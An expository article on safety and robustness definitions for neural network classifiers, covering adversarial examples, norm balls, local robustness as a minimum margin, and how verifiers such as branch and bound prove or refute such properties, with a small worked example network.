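# Region-Based Safety Definitions for Neural Network Classifiers

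## Background: classifiers, activations and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "bird". Many image classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Under one kind of safety definition, a classifier is safe at an input if it gives the same label to every point in some region around that input. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) proposed a definition of this kind, both for regions of images and for regions inside the network. The definition draws on machine learning and on formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that programs behave as they should.

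### Networks, activations and labels

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer after the first computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The input layer holds the input, the output layer holds one score for each class, and the layers in between are hidden layers.

Each number in a hidden layer comes from one neuron, which typically multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes the neuron as on when it passes its total through and off when it outputs zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during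 verification.

The activation of an input at layer k is the vector of values that layer k computes for that input. If the first two layers apply the functions φ₁ and φ₂, the activation of x at layer 2 is φ₂(φ₁(x)). The activation at layer 0 is x itself. Each activation is a point in its layer's own space, which has one dimension per neuron. These spaces are large, and even a small network for handwritten digits that Huang and colleagues mention has 21,632 neurons in its first layer.

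The label is the class with the highest output score. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes, so a class is the label when its margin is positive. A margin of zero is a tie, and most definitions assume that ties do not occur. Some networks convert the scores into probabilities at the end, but the usual conversion keeps their order and therefore the label.

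A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons and two classes is small enough to check by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- score A = h1
- score B = h2 + 1

At the input (2, 1) the hidden activation is (3, 1). Score A is 3 and score B is 2, so the margin of A is 1 and the label is A. At (2, 0.4) the activation is (2.4, 1.6), the scores are 2.4 and 2.6, and the label is B.

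Different inputs can share an activation. The inputs (1, 2) and (0, 3) both give (3, 0) because h2 is off at both, so the network can no longer distinguish them. The preimage of an activation is the set of all inputs that produce it. For (3, 1) the preimage is the single point (2, 1), while for (3, 0) it is a half-line.

The phrase "activation region" has two meanings. It can mean a set of activations around a given one in a hidden layer, which we call a hidden-layer region. It can also mean the set of all inputs that activate exactly the same neurons, which we call a pattern region, as in Hanin and Rolnick (2019), *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*.

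### Images as points

A computer stores a greyscale image as one number per pixel and a colour image as three. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each greyscale image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so an image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Altering an image moves it to another point, and a norm measures the distance between the two.

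If a two-pixel image changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.1), the first pixel moves by 0.3 and the second by 0.4.

- The L1 norm adds the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity norm takes the largest single change: 0.4.

With more pixels, the norms can rank two changes differently. If every pixel of an MNIST image becomes 0.1 brighter, the L-infinity distance is 0.1, the L2 distance is 2.8 and the L1 distance is 78.4. If only one pixel changes, from black to white, all three distances are 1. The uniform brightening is therefore smaller in L-infinity but much larger in L1.

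### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a very small change to a correctly classified image can make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers had generally assumed that a classifier that does well on test images also does well on images very close to them. Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would make the network give a wrong label they had chosen, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. The search succeeded for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images, which they called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. They got AlexNet, a well-known network for classifying photographs, to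 label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a formal definition of adversarial examples that relies on human judgement. It starts from an input x that the network and a person classify alike. Another input is an adversarial example if it lies within a stated distance of x, a person would still give it the class of x, and the network gives it a different label. Despite the name, the definition does not require an adversary. In one of the survey's illustrations, a network labels a green traffic light as red after a change to a single pixel. More recent work often refers to human judgement only informally. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a natural-looking input that may seem identical to the original but that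 the network misclassifies because of a small, well-crafted change.

Adversarial changes have to be well crafted, because random changes of the same size do very little. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Adversarial changes with an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. In a further illustration, noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

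Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the main cause of adversarial examples is the linear nature of the networks. To see why this is plausible, suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If each pixel shifts by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the score, each contributes only 0.005, but together they raise the score by 3.92. If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.14, which is 28 times less. A real network is not a single weighted sum, but a ReLU network behaves like one as long as no neuron switches on or off.

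### Testing and verification

Testing means running the network on selected inputs and checking the results. It can find mistakes, but it doesn't establish how the network behaves on untested inputs, and the noise experiments show that a random selection can be badly misleading. Testing every input is also infeasible. If each pixel of an MNIST image can stay the same or change by one grey level in either direction, there are up to 3 to the power 784 possible images, a number with 375 digits.

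*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states the general verification problem as deciding whether a given property of a network holds for every input in a given set. For classifiers, the property is often that an input gets the same label as one fixed input. The answer is yes or no, and in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) a "no" comes with a counterexample, an input in the set for which the property fails.

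Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but whether it is also an adversarial example depends on how a person would label the picture.

A program that tries to prove such claims is a verifier. It is sound if its proofs are always right, and complete if it can always decide the question, given enough time. The small network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. Take all inputs that differ from (2, 1) by at most 0.3 in each coordinate, so that x1 runs from 1.7 to 2.3 and x2 from 0.7 to 1.3. One simple method pushes these ranges through the network:

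- x1 + x2 lies between 2.4 and 3.6, so score A is at least 2.4.
- x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 and 1.6, so score B is at most 2.6.

The two ranges overlap, so the method cannot rule out that B wins somewhere in the square, although A wins everywhere. Both neurons are on throughout the square, so the margin of A is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1) = 2·x2 − 1, which never falls below 0.4. The method misses this because it bounds each score separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x1 and x2. Score A is 2.4 only at (1.7, 0.7), and score B is 2.6 only at (2.3, 0.7), so the two values never occur together. *FAME* (2026) describes this outcome as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The method is still sound, and on a square of half-width 0.2 it proves that A wins, because score A is at least 2.6 and score B is at most 2.4.

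A complete verifier can get the exact answer by treating the on and off cases of each neuron separately, as the margin formula did. But N neurons that could each be on or off have up to 2^N combinations, and although good verifiers discard most of them early, no known method avoids this exponential growth in every instance. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, and that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice.

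Verifiers compete every year on common problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition. Under the previous year's rules, given in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it.

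That rule leaves a gap on the hardest problems, where nobody has found a counterexample. A verifier might claim a proof that no other tool can match, and existing benchmarks have no known correct answer to compare it with. *SoundnessBench* is a set of test problems designed to address this gap. A proof claimed by a particular piece of software therefore gives a somewhat weaker guarantee than the sound method it is meant to implement.

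### The missing specification

Verification also needs a property to prove, and for many programs the property is easy to find. Albarghouthi recalls that in 1949 Alan Turing proved a small program correct by showing that it always computes the factorial of its input. The factorial has a mathematical definition, so Turing had something to compare the program with.

Some neural networks allow at least partial statements of the same sort. One much-studied network advises an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. It scores each possible manoeuvre and recommends the one with the lowest score. Under one of its requirements, if the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, while the network's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. An expert on collision avoidance had to think of that rule, and a list of such rules may miss cases, but each rule is a precise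 statement about numbers.

Nobody can write such a rule for "this picture shows a car", which is why people use machine learning for the task. Huang and colleagues say that image classification has no "formal specification in the usual sense", and that the standard is the class a person would assign. Formally, this standard is a function, the human oracle, that maps each image to that class. Its values are known only for the images that someone has labelled, and the network is an attempt to extend it to all the others.

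The traditional statistical response is to measure a classifier by its risk, the probability that it misclassifies an image when images arrive with their usual frequencies. A low risk is useful, but it is an average, so it gives no guarantee about the particular image in front of a car's camera. The networks for which Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples also had a low risk. For example, the 100-100-10 network misclassified only 1.64% of its test images.

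A local requirement avoids part of the difficulty, because nobody has to know the human oracle everywhere if it is safe to assume that it stays constant close to a labelled image. The survey approximates the oracle this way in its traffic-light example, treating any two images within a very small distance of each other as the same. The assumption replaces a standard that nobody can write down with a property that a verifier can work on, namely that the label must not change near the image.

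## The definition: one label throughout a region

Huang and colleagues call their version of this property general safety. It concerns a network N with layers 0 to n, an input x, and a region η in one chosen layer k. Let α(x, k) be the activation of x at layer k, and let η contain it. N is safe for x and η if

α(y, n) = α(x, n) for every activation α(y, k) in η.

In words, every point of the region leads to the same label as x. The shorthand in the paper is N, η ⊨ x.

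Huang and colleagues use α(x, n) for the class with the highest score, although the symbol would normally stand for the vector of output scores. The scores can therefore change within the region as long as the same class keeps the highest one. If the score vectors had to be equal, nearly every network would fail, because the scores shift a little whenever the input does.

### How the parts work

A claim that a network is safe is incomplete unless it specifies the input x and the region η, as the small network from the background section shows. At x = (2, 1) and layer 0, the network is safe for the square of half-width 0.3 around x, because the label is A everywhere in the square. It is unsafe for the square of half-width 0.6, which contains (2, 0.4), where the label is B. It is also unsafe at the input (2, 0.6) with the original half-width of 0.3, because that square extends down to (2, 0.3),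 where the label is also B.

At layer k = 0, the region is a set of inputs, often a norm ball around x. At later layers, it is a set of hidden activations, and the network runs only its remaining layers on each of them. In both cases, the change happens at layer k and the labels are compared at the output.

A single point with a different label makes the network unsafe, however unlikely that input is. This makes the property much harder to satisfy than spot checks suggest. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to recognise clothing and traffic signs, and examined L-infinity balls of radius 0.1. At random points in the balls, one closely related requirement held in 100% of cases and another in more than 98%. They then ran the verifier Marabou on networks of the same design with fewer neurons. For the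 ordinarily trained clothing network, only 1.5% of the images had the correct label throughout the ball.

### From a constant label to a correct one

The definition does not refer to people, so a proof of safety does not by itself show that the label is right. Huang and colleagues connect the definition to human judgment separately, in Assumption 1. They assume that the region contains only activations that a human observer considers close enough to α(x, k) that they "should be classified the same as x".

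For a region of images, let f be the human oracle and g the function that gives the network's label.

1. People give every point y of the region the class they give x: f(y) = f(x).
2. The network is right at x: g(x) = f(x).
3. The network's label is constant: g(y) = g(x).

It follows that g(y) = g(x) = f(x) = f(y), so the network is right at every point of the region. A verifier establishes only that the network's label is constant. Somebody still has to check that this label matches a human one at x, and it takes evidence from people to show that they would give every point in the region the same label.

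Suppose the network reads a stop sign x as a speed limit sign, and does so at every point of the region. The definition still counts the network as safe there. If people see a stop sign throughout the region, the proof of safety shows that the network is wrong everywhere in it. The ordinarily trained networks of Casadio and colleagues mislabelled 11.8% of the clothing and 7.6% of the traffic signs in their test sets. Those errors are easy to detect because test images come with labels. An image that a car's camera has just taken has no label to check against, so a proof of safety computed on the road cannot show that the car has read the sign correctly.

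If the network's label changes somewhere in the region, the network is unsafe, and any point where the label differs from the one at x is a counterexample. When people see one class throughout the region and the network is right at x, the counterexample is also an adversarial example. But if the network is wrong at x, its label at the counterexample may be correct. A counterexample also doesn't show how much of the region the network gets wrong, which could be a single point or most of the region.

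If people would not give the whole region one class, a network can count as safe only by misclassifying part of it. Suppose a region around a handwritten 7 also contains an image people read as a 1. A network that labels both images as people do counts as unsafe, because its label changes within the region. A safe network must give both images the same label, so proving it safe also proves that it mislabels at least one of them.

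Casadio and colleagues point out that requiring a constant label makes sense only where no boundary between classes crosses the region. They think this is usually a fair assumption, because most datasets give each image a single label, but they warn that images near a boundary can make the requirements contradict one another. For example, if two images with different correct labels are 0.2 apart in L-infinity and each has a ball of radius 0.1, the image halfway between them belongs to both balls, and no network can give it both labels.

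It makes no sense to require safety at every input. If a network were safe at every possible image for balls of some fixed radius, one could turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a car in steps smaller than the radius, and the label would never change. Only a classifier that gives every image the same label could meet that requirement. The definition is useful for inputs that lie well inside their class, and somebody has to select those inputs.

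Huang and colleagues changed their description of the region between the first version of their paper (2016) and the conference version (2017). In the first version, all points in the region have the same true class, as classified by a person. They conceded that such a region is "difficult, if not impossible, to define precisely" and that one has to look for approximations. In the conference version, a person cannot tell the points apart, which implies that they share a class. This condition is stronger, because two photographs of a car from different angles share a class but are easy to tell apart. It also fits poorly with the paper's own examples of image changes, which include scratches and weather conditions. The formal definition and Assumption 1 stayed the same, and the argument above needs only the shared class.

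### Risk, average distance and output ranges

Risk, the misclassification probability from the background section, measures how often the network's labels differ from those people would give. Safety depends only on whether the network gives the same label throughout a region, so neither low risk nor safety guarantees the other. A network that labels every input "car" is safe at every input, for every region, but misclassifies everything that is not a car. A network can also classify most test images correctly and be safe at almost none of them, as the clothing experiment suggests.

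*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead measures how far an input has to move before its label changes. As Huang and colleagues describe this measure, robustness at a point is the size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a classifier's robustness is the average of these sizes over the distribution of inputs. Fawzi and colleagues proved upper limits on robustness for linear and quadratic classifiers. When the classes are hard to distinguish, in a sense the paper defines precisely, no classifier of these types is robust, even if its accuracy is good.

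An average suits a theorem about a whole type of classifier, but it can hide differences between individual inputs. Suppose the smallest distance that changes the label is 0.2 at each of ten images for network P, but 0.02 at five of them and 0.38 at the other five for network Q. The average is 0.2 for both networks, but with balls of radius 0.1, P is safe at all ten images and Q at only five. Huang and colleagues also object on practical grounds that averages over the distribution of images are difficult to estimate accurately in high dimensions.

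In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) call a classifier (x, ε)-robust if every input within L-infinity distance ε of x has the same label as x. This is general safety with k = 0 and a norm ball as the region. They define the pointwise robustness at x, written ρ, as the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the radii at which the classifier is not robust. The classifier is therefore safe on every ball around x with radius below ρ and unsafe on every ball with radius above ρ.

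For the small network at (2, 1), ρ is 0.5. When both neurons are on, the margin of A is 2·x2 − 1, which reaches zero at x2 = 0.5. The network labels every point A in any smaller square, but it labels some points B in any larger one. At exactly 0.5, the two classes tie along the square's lower edge.

Bastani and colleagues also summarise ρ over many inputs, using two statistics with a fixed threshold ε:

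- The adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with ρ ≤ ε.
- The adversarial severity is the average of ρ over those inputs alone, so a smaller number is worse.

With ε = 0.1, network P has a frequency of zero, while Q has a frequency of one half and a severity of 0.02. These numbers distinguish the two networks, although the plain average does not. In their experiments, Bastani and colleagues set ε to 20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, intending the change to be too small to affect how people classify the image.

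Huang and colleagues group this work with the distribution-based notions in one passage, and in another they say that pointwise robustness corresponds to general safety. Both descriptions are fair, because the work defines ρ for a single input and defines frequency and severity over a distribution.

Bastani and colleagues also showed why the definition has to cover every point, not just those that one attack finds. They retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples from an existing search method. The new network was more robust than the old one when measured with that method, but their own search method showed no such improvement. Their method also searches only part of the space around x, so the distance it finds can be larger than the true ρ but not smaller. It can therefore show that a network is unsafe for some radius, but cannot prove that the network is safe.

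An older definition of "safe" concerns the range of a network's output rather than its label. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) call a network safe if its output stays between two thresholds, l and h, for every input in its domain. Their case study was a network that predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's hand from the angles of the arm's six joints. All the training positions lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, so the designers expected the predictions to stay there too. The network's typical error was only 0.024 metres, but verification showed that it was unsafe for thresholds of ±0.35, ±0.45 and ±0.55 metres, and safe for ±0.575.

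This property needs no reference input, because the engineer sets the thresholds and they apply to the whole domain. The same is true of the rules for the collision-avoidance network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives another such rule: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". General safety instead takes its standard from the reference input x.

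The two kinds of property still have a common mathematical form. Huang and colleagues restate the range property as a requirement that every input in an input region produces an output in a given output region. If the output region contains exactly the score vectors in which x's label has the highest score, the requirement becomes general safety at layer 0. Equivalently, the margin of that label must stay positive for every input in the input region. A verifier for output ranges can therefore often check labels too.

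### What has to stay fixed

General safety requires the network to keep the label it gives an input x throughout the region around x. A definition could instead require the correct label, or require the output scores to stay close to their values at x. Casadio and colleagues compare four such requirements. In each, x is a labelled image, c is its correct class, F is the network's output vector, and the condition must hold for every input y within distance ε of x.

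- Classification robustness: the label of y is c.
- Strong classification robustness: the network gives class c a probability above a threshold t at y.
- Standard robustness: the distance between F(y) and F(x) is at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the distance between F(y) and F(x) is at most L times the distance between y and x.

Classification robustness is slightly stronger than general safety on the same ball. Because the ball includes x, the network must label x correctly as well as give the same label to every other point in the ball. At the misread stop sign, the network satisfies general safety but not classification robustness.

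Whether to compare against the correct label or the network's own output depends on the purpose. For training, Casadio and colleagues prefer the network's current output. A training penalty based on the correct label also penalizes a network that is stable but wrong, so the engineer can't weight accuracy and robustness separately. But someone who wants to know whether the car will read the sign correctly needs both. The two versions differ only in whether they check that the network classifies x correctly, and it seems best to report that check separately.

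Strong classification robustness requires the correct class's probability to reach a threshold t throughout the region. It uses a probability because the usual training methods adjust a network to reduce a penalty that must change smoothly, and picking the highest score does not change smoothly. If t is above 0.5, as in an earlier training method that used 0.52, strong classification robustness implies classification robustness, because no other class can have a higher probability. At t = 0.4 the implication fails, since the correct class could have a probability of 0.42 and another class 0.58. The reverse implication fails even at t = 0.52, since with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 the first class is the label but does not reach the threshold.

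Lipschitz robustness takes its name from the Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs, the distance between the outputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs. The constant limits how steep the function can be. Lipschitz robustness requires this bound only for pairs that include x.

In the small network, a change of at most r in each input changes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 by at most 2r, and ReLU never enlarges a change. Each score therefore changes by at most 2r, so L = 2 when both distances are measured in the L-infinity norm.

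Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because y is within ε of x. The converse fails because standard robustness permits an output change of δ even when y is extremely close to x, so the ratio of the two distances can exceed any L chosen in advance. A ReLU network always has a finite Lipschitz constant, so in practice the issue is whether the network meets a particular L.

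Neither the requirement on labels nor the requirement on output changes implies the other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten digit that a network considers 51% likely to be a 7. If a small change to the image raises the figure to 91%, the label stays the same but the output changes a lot. If the change lowers it to 49%, the output barely changes but the label switches to 9. They argue that standard robustness, which limits output changes, is right to reject the first case and accept the second, because the image is ambiguous and a small loss of confidence is harmless. That is convincing if a later stage of the system uses the probabilities. If the system acts only on the label, only the drop to 49% affects what it does. The two requirements agree in their examples of a digit that starts at 85%, where a fall to 83% satisfies both and a fall to 45% violates both.

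The margin connects the two groups. If no score moves by more than δ, the margin at x can shrink by at most 2δ, since the top score may fall while a rival rises. The label stays constant whenever the margin at x is larger than 2δ. With a Lipschitz constant L, the network is therefore safe for every radius below the margin divided by 2L. For the small network at (2, 1), the margin is 1 and L is 2, which proves safety for radii below 0.25. The true limit is 0.5. The bound is lower because it allows for score A falling and score B rising by the maximum together, although these changes require x1 to move in opposite directions.

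Casadio and colleagues used Marabou to check 200 test images from each dataset, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. They trained one network normally and three with penalties for violating a particular requirement. The table gives the percentage of images for which the requirement held throughout the ball.

| Training | Clothing: correct label | Clothing: output within δ | Signs: correct label | Signs: output within δ |
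|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard robustness | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

The traffic-sign network with Lipschitz training kept its output within the bound for 97% of the signs, but its label was correct throughout the ball for only 4.5%. A bound of 10 guarantees a constant label only if the margin exceeds 20, and for most signs the margin was evidently smaller.

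No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness for any image, including the networks trained for it. The parameter values explain part of the gap. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, Lipschitz robustness limits the output change to 1 even at the edge of the ball, so it is at least ten times as strict as the standard requirement with δ = 10. Casadio and colleagues also say that checking Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou, so the zeros may partly result from the verifier's limitations.

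They conclude that the two requirements on labels are best avoided because they can become inconsistent near a class boundary, but acknowledge that classification robustness is the easiest of the four to interpret. Bounding the output means justifying a choice of δ or L, and it is hard to say what it would mean for two probability distributions to be at most twice as far apart as two images. With a requirement on the label, one only has to choose the region.

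## Bounded perturbation of the input

When the region is a norm ball around an input, safety at that input is called local robustness. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that the vast majority of work on local robustness uses L-infinity balls. Norm balls are popular partly because they are easy to specify, requiring only a norm and a radius.

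### Local robustness as a minimum margin

Let B(x, r) be the norm ball of radius r around x. For images, it usually leaves out points with a pixel value below 0 or above 1, because no image has such values. If c is the label of x and s_j(y) is the score of class j at y, the network is locally robust at x for radius r when the margin of c stays positive throughout the ball:

min over y in B(x, r) of [ s_c(y) − max over j ≠ c of s_j(y) ] > 0.

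Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) use this form in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. It reduces a question about infinitely many labels to the sign of the minimum margin. A verifier doesn't need to compute that minimum exactly, because any lower bound above zero is a proof and any point with a negative margin is a counterexample. With ten classes, the verifier can compare c with each of its nine rivals separately and take the worst result.

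In the small network, the margin of A near (2, 1) is 2·x2 − 1. The lowest value of x2 in the L-infinity ball of radius r around that point is 1 − r, so the minimum margin is 1 − 2r. This minimum is 0.2 at r = 0.4, zero at r = 0.5, and −0.2 at r = 0.6, which the margin reaches at (2, 0.4).

(Above r = 0.5, the neuron h2 switches off in one corner of the ball and the formula changes there, but the margin in that corner is well above zero.)

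The maximum safe radius at x, which Bastani and colleagues call pointwise robustness, is 0.5 here. A verifier that returns only yes or no can approximate this radius by repeatedly testing the midpoint between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest known to be unsafe.

Certified accuracy summarises local robustness over a test set as the share of inputs for which a verifier has proved that the network gives the correct label throughout the ball. Since the ball contains the test input, certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. An input counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time on it, so certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network.

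### The choice of norm

A radius means little without its norm. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image extends to an L2 distance of 2.8, as the uniform brightening in the background section showed. An L2 ball needs that radius to contain the whole L-infinity ball, but then it also contains images in which seven pixels have gone from black to white, a change with an L2 distance of √7, or about 2.65. A proof for the L-infinity ball covers the L2 ball of radius 0.1, where no pixel can change by more than 0.1, but it doesn't cover even one pixel changing by 0.2.

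The norm also determines how much a perturbation within a given radius can lower the margin. Suppose the margin at some image is 1 and that near it the margin behaves like the background section's weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the largest possible drop in the margin is as follows.

- In the L-infinity ball, every pixel moves by r in the harmful direction, and the margin drops by 78.4r. The maximum safe radius is about 0.013.
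- In the L2 ball, the drop is 2.8r, which gives a maximum safe radius of about 0.36.
- In the L1 ball, the drop is only 0.1r, and the maximum safe radius is 10.

In the small network, the maximum safe radius at (2, 1) is 0.5 in all three norms, because the shortest way to the boundary changes only x2.

Some work instead limits the number of changed pixels and lets each take any allowed value. This count is usually called the L0 norm, although it is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count the same. In the weighted-sum example, one pixel can lower the margin by at most 0.1, so the network is safe against changes to any nine pixels. Real networks are harder to verify because there are so many possible choices of pixels. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, count about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels of an MNIST image. Their verifier proves safety for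 large groups of choices together and divides a group only when the proof fails. With five changeable pixels, it proved 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier tool.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

The cat-to-car argument in the previous section ruled out robustness at every image with one fixed radius. Letting the radius vary between inputs and be arbitrarily small doesn't help. If a classifier on a connected input space is locally robust at every point, each with its own positive radius, it must give every point the same label.

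For images, a straight line is enough for the proof, because any mixture of two images is also an image, so the line between them stays inside the input space. Suppose image a has the label A and image b has a different label. Starting at a, the unbroken stretch of label A ends at some point p on the line to b.

- If p has the label A, then p is not b, and there are points with other labels arbitrarily close beyond it.
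- If p has another label, then p is not a, and the points just before it have the label A.

In both cases, every ball around p contains two labels, however small the ball is. The classifier is therefore not locally robust at p.

The general proof uses open sets. If the classifier is locally robust everywhere, the inputs with any given label form an open set, because each of them has a ball of inputs with the same label around it. These sets are disjoint and cover the whole input space. By definition, two or more disjoint, non-empty open sets cannot cover a connected space, so only one label can occur if the input space is connected.

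In the small network, p is the point where the line crosses the boundary between A and B. Near (2, 1), that boundary is x2 = 0.5. With a fixed radius r, failures occur at every input within r of the boundary.

Stored images are a slight exception, since a pixel usually has only 256 possible values and the space of images is therefore not connected. If the L-infinity radius is below 1/255, each ball contains a single stored image and every classifier is robust. At a radius of 1/255, every pixel can change by one grey level at once. Any image can then be changed into any other in at most 255 such steps, so a classifier that is robust at every image must again give them all the same label.

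The usual response is to claim robustness only at chosen data points. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen explain that a network's designer would like to cover every "relevant" ball, but relevance has no formal definition, so balls around test images serve as a substitute, which avoids the contradiction. They found that the two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in L-infinity, so balls with a radius below 0.165 around the test images don't overlap, and a network could in principle be robust on all of them. But, as they acknowledge, robustness at the test images doesn't guarantee robustness at unseen ones. Even checking a test set is slow. Their method groups images that activate similar neurons and verifies them together, which reduced the average analysis time from 13 hours to 5.

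Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed in 2021 letting the classifier abstain. Two inputs within distance r of each other must then not receive different classes, but an abstention is compatible with any class. For r = 0.1, the small network near (2, 1) could answer A when x2 is above 0.55, answer B when it is below 0.45, and abstain in between. Every input classified as A is then more than 0.1 away from every input classified as B. The impossibility proof no longer applies, because it depends on treating any change of output as a failure.

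The Lipschitz constant from the previous section gives a practical rule for abstaining. The difference between two scores changes by at most 2Lr over a distance r, so two inputs within r of each other can't receive different classes if the network answers only when its margin exceeds Lr. For the small network, with L = 2 and r = 0.1, this means abstaining whenever the margin is 0.2 or less, so it answers A only when x2 is above 0.6. The rule is safe but abstains more often than necessary. A classifier that always abstains also meets the requirement, so such a claim is informative only alongside the share of real inputs that get an answer.

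Global robustness can also be defined for scores instead of labels. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a network (ε, δ)-globally robust in one of its outputs if, for any two inputs in a given box that are within ε of each other, that output differs by at most δ. A label can still change at a boundary, as long as the scores change by at most δ. Both scores of the small network satisfy this everywhere with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. The definition suits controllers such as adaptive cruise control, their example, where similar traffic situations shouldn't lead to drastically different actions.

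If a global proof of this kind covers every score of a classifier, the margin rule from the previous section applies at any new input in the box, so a margin above 2δ guarantees a constant label on the part of the ε-ball that lies in the box, without another run of the verifier. Such a proof is hard to obtain because the verifier has to track two inputs through the network at once. Fukuda and colleagues do this by bounding the difference between the two values of each neuron and splitting the problem when the bounds are too loose. Their method is still incomplete, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that global verifiers don't scale to networks as large as local verifiers can handle.

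### How verifiers decide

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* sets out as a short algorithm.

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. A neuron that may be on or off makes the calculation nonlinear, so the verifier encloses its ReLU between straight lines.
2. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete.
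3. Otherwise, choose an uncertain neuron and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. The ReLU is exactly linear in each.
4. Repeat this for every unproved case until all the bounds are positive or a real counterexample turns up.

The small network needs one split at the input (1.5, 1.5) with an L-infinity radius of 0.8. Both inputs then run from 0.7 to 2.3. The neuron h1 is always on, but the total entering h2 is x1 − x2, which runs from −1.6 to 1.6. On that range, the straight line 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.8 lies on or above the ReLU. Putting the line in place of h2 gives

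margin of A ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.8,

and the right-hand side is lowest at (0.7, 0.7), where it is −0.4. This doesn't settle the question. After the split, the case with h2 on has a margin of 2·x2 − 1, and the case with h2 off has a margin of x1 + x2 − 1. Neither falls below 0.4, so the network is locally robust.

The number of cases can grow exponentially, so the order of splitting matters greatly. *Mining Verdict Boundaries* uses the fact that the bound nearly always improves as splits accumulate. It fixes several neurons at once, then searches for the point where the bound becomes positive. This reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

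Most tools also search for counterexamples directly. A common technique, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most reduces the margin and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. When a counterexample exists, this often finds one in seconds, but a failed search does not prove that there are none.

### What current verifiers can settle

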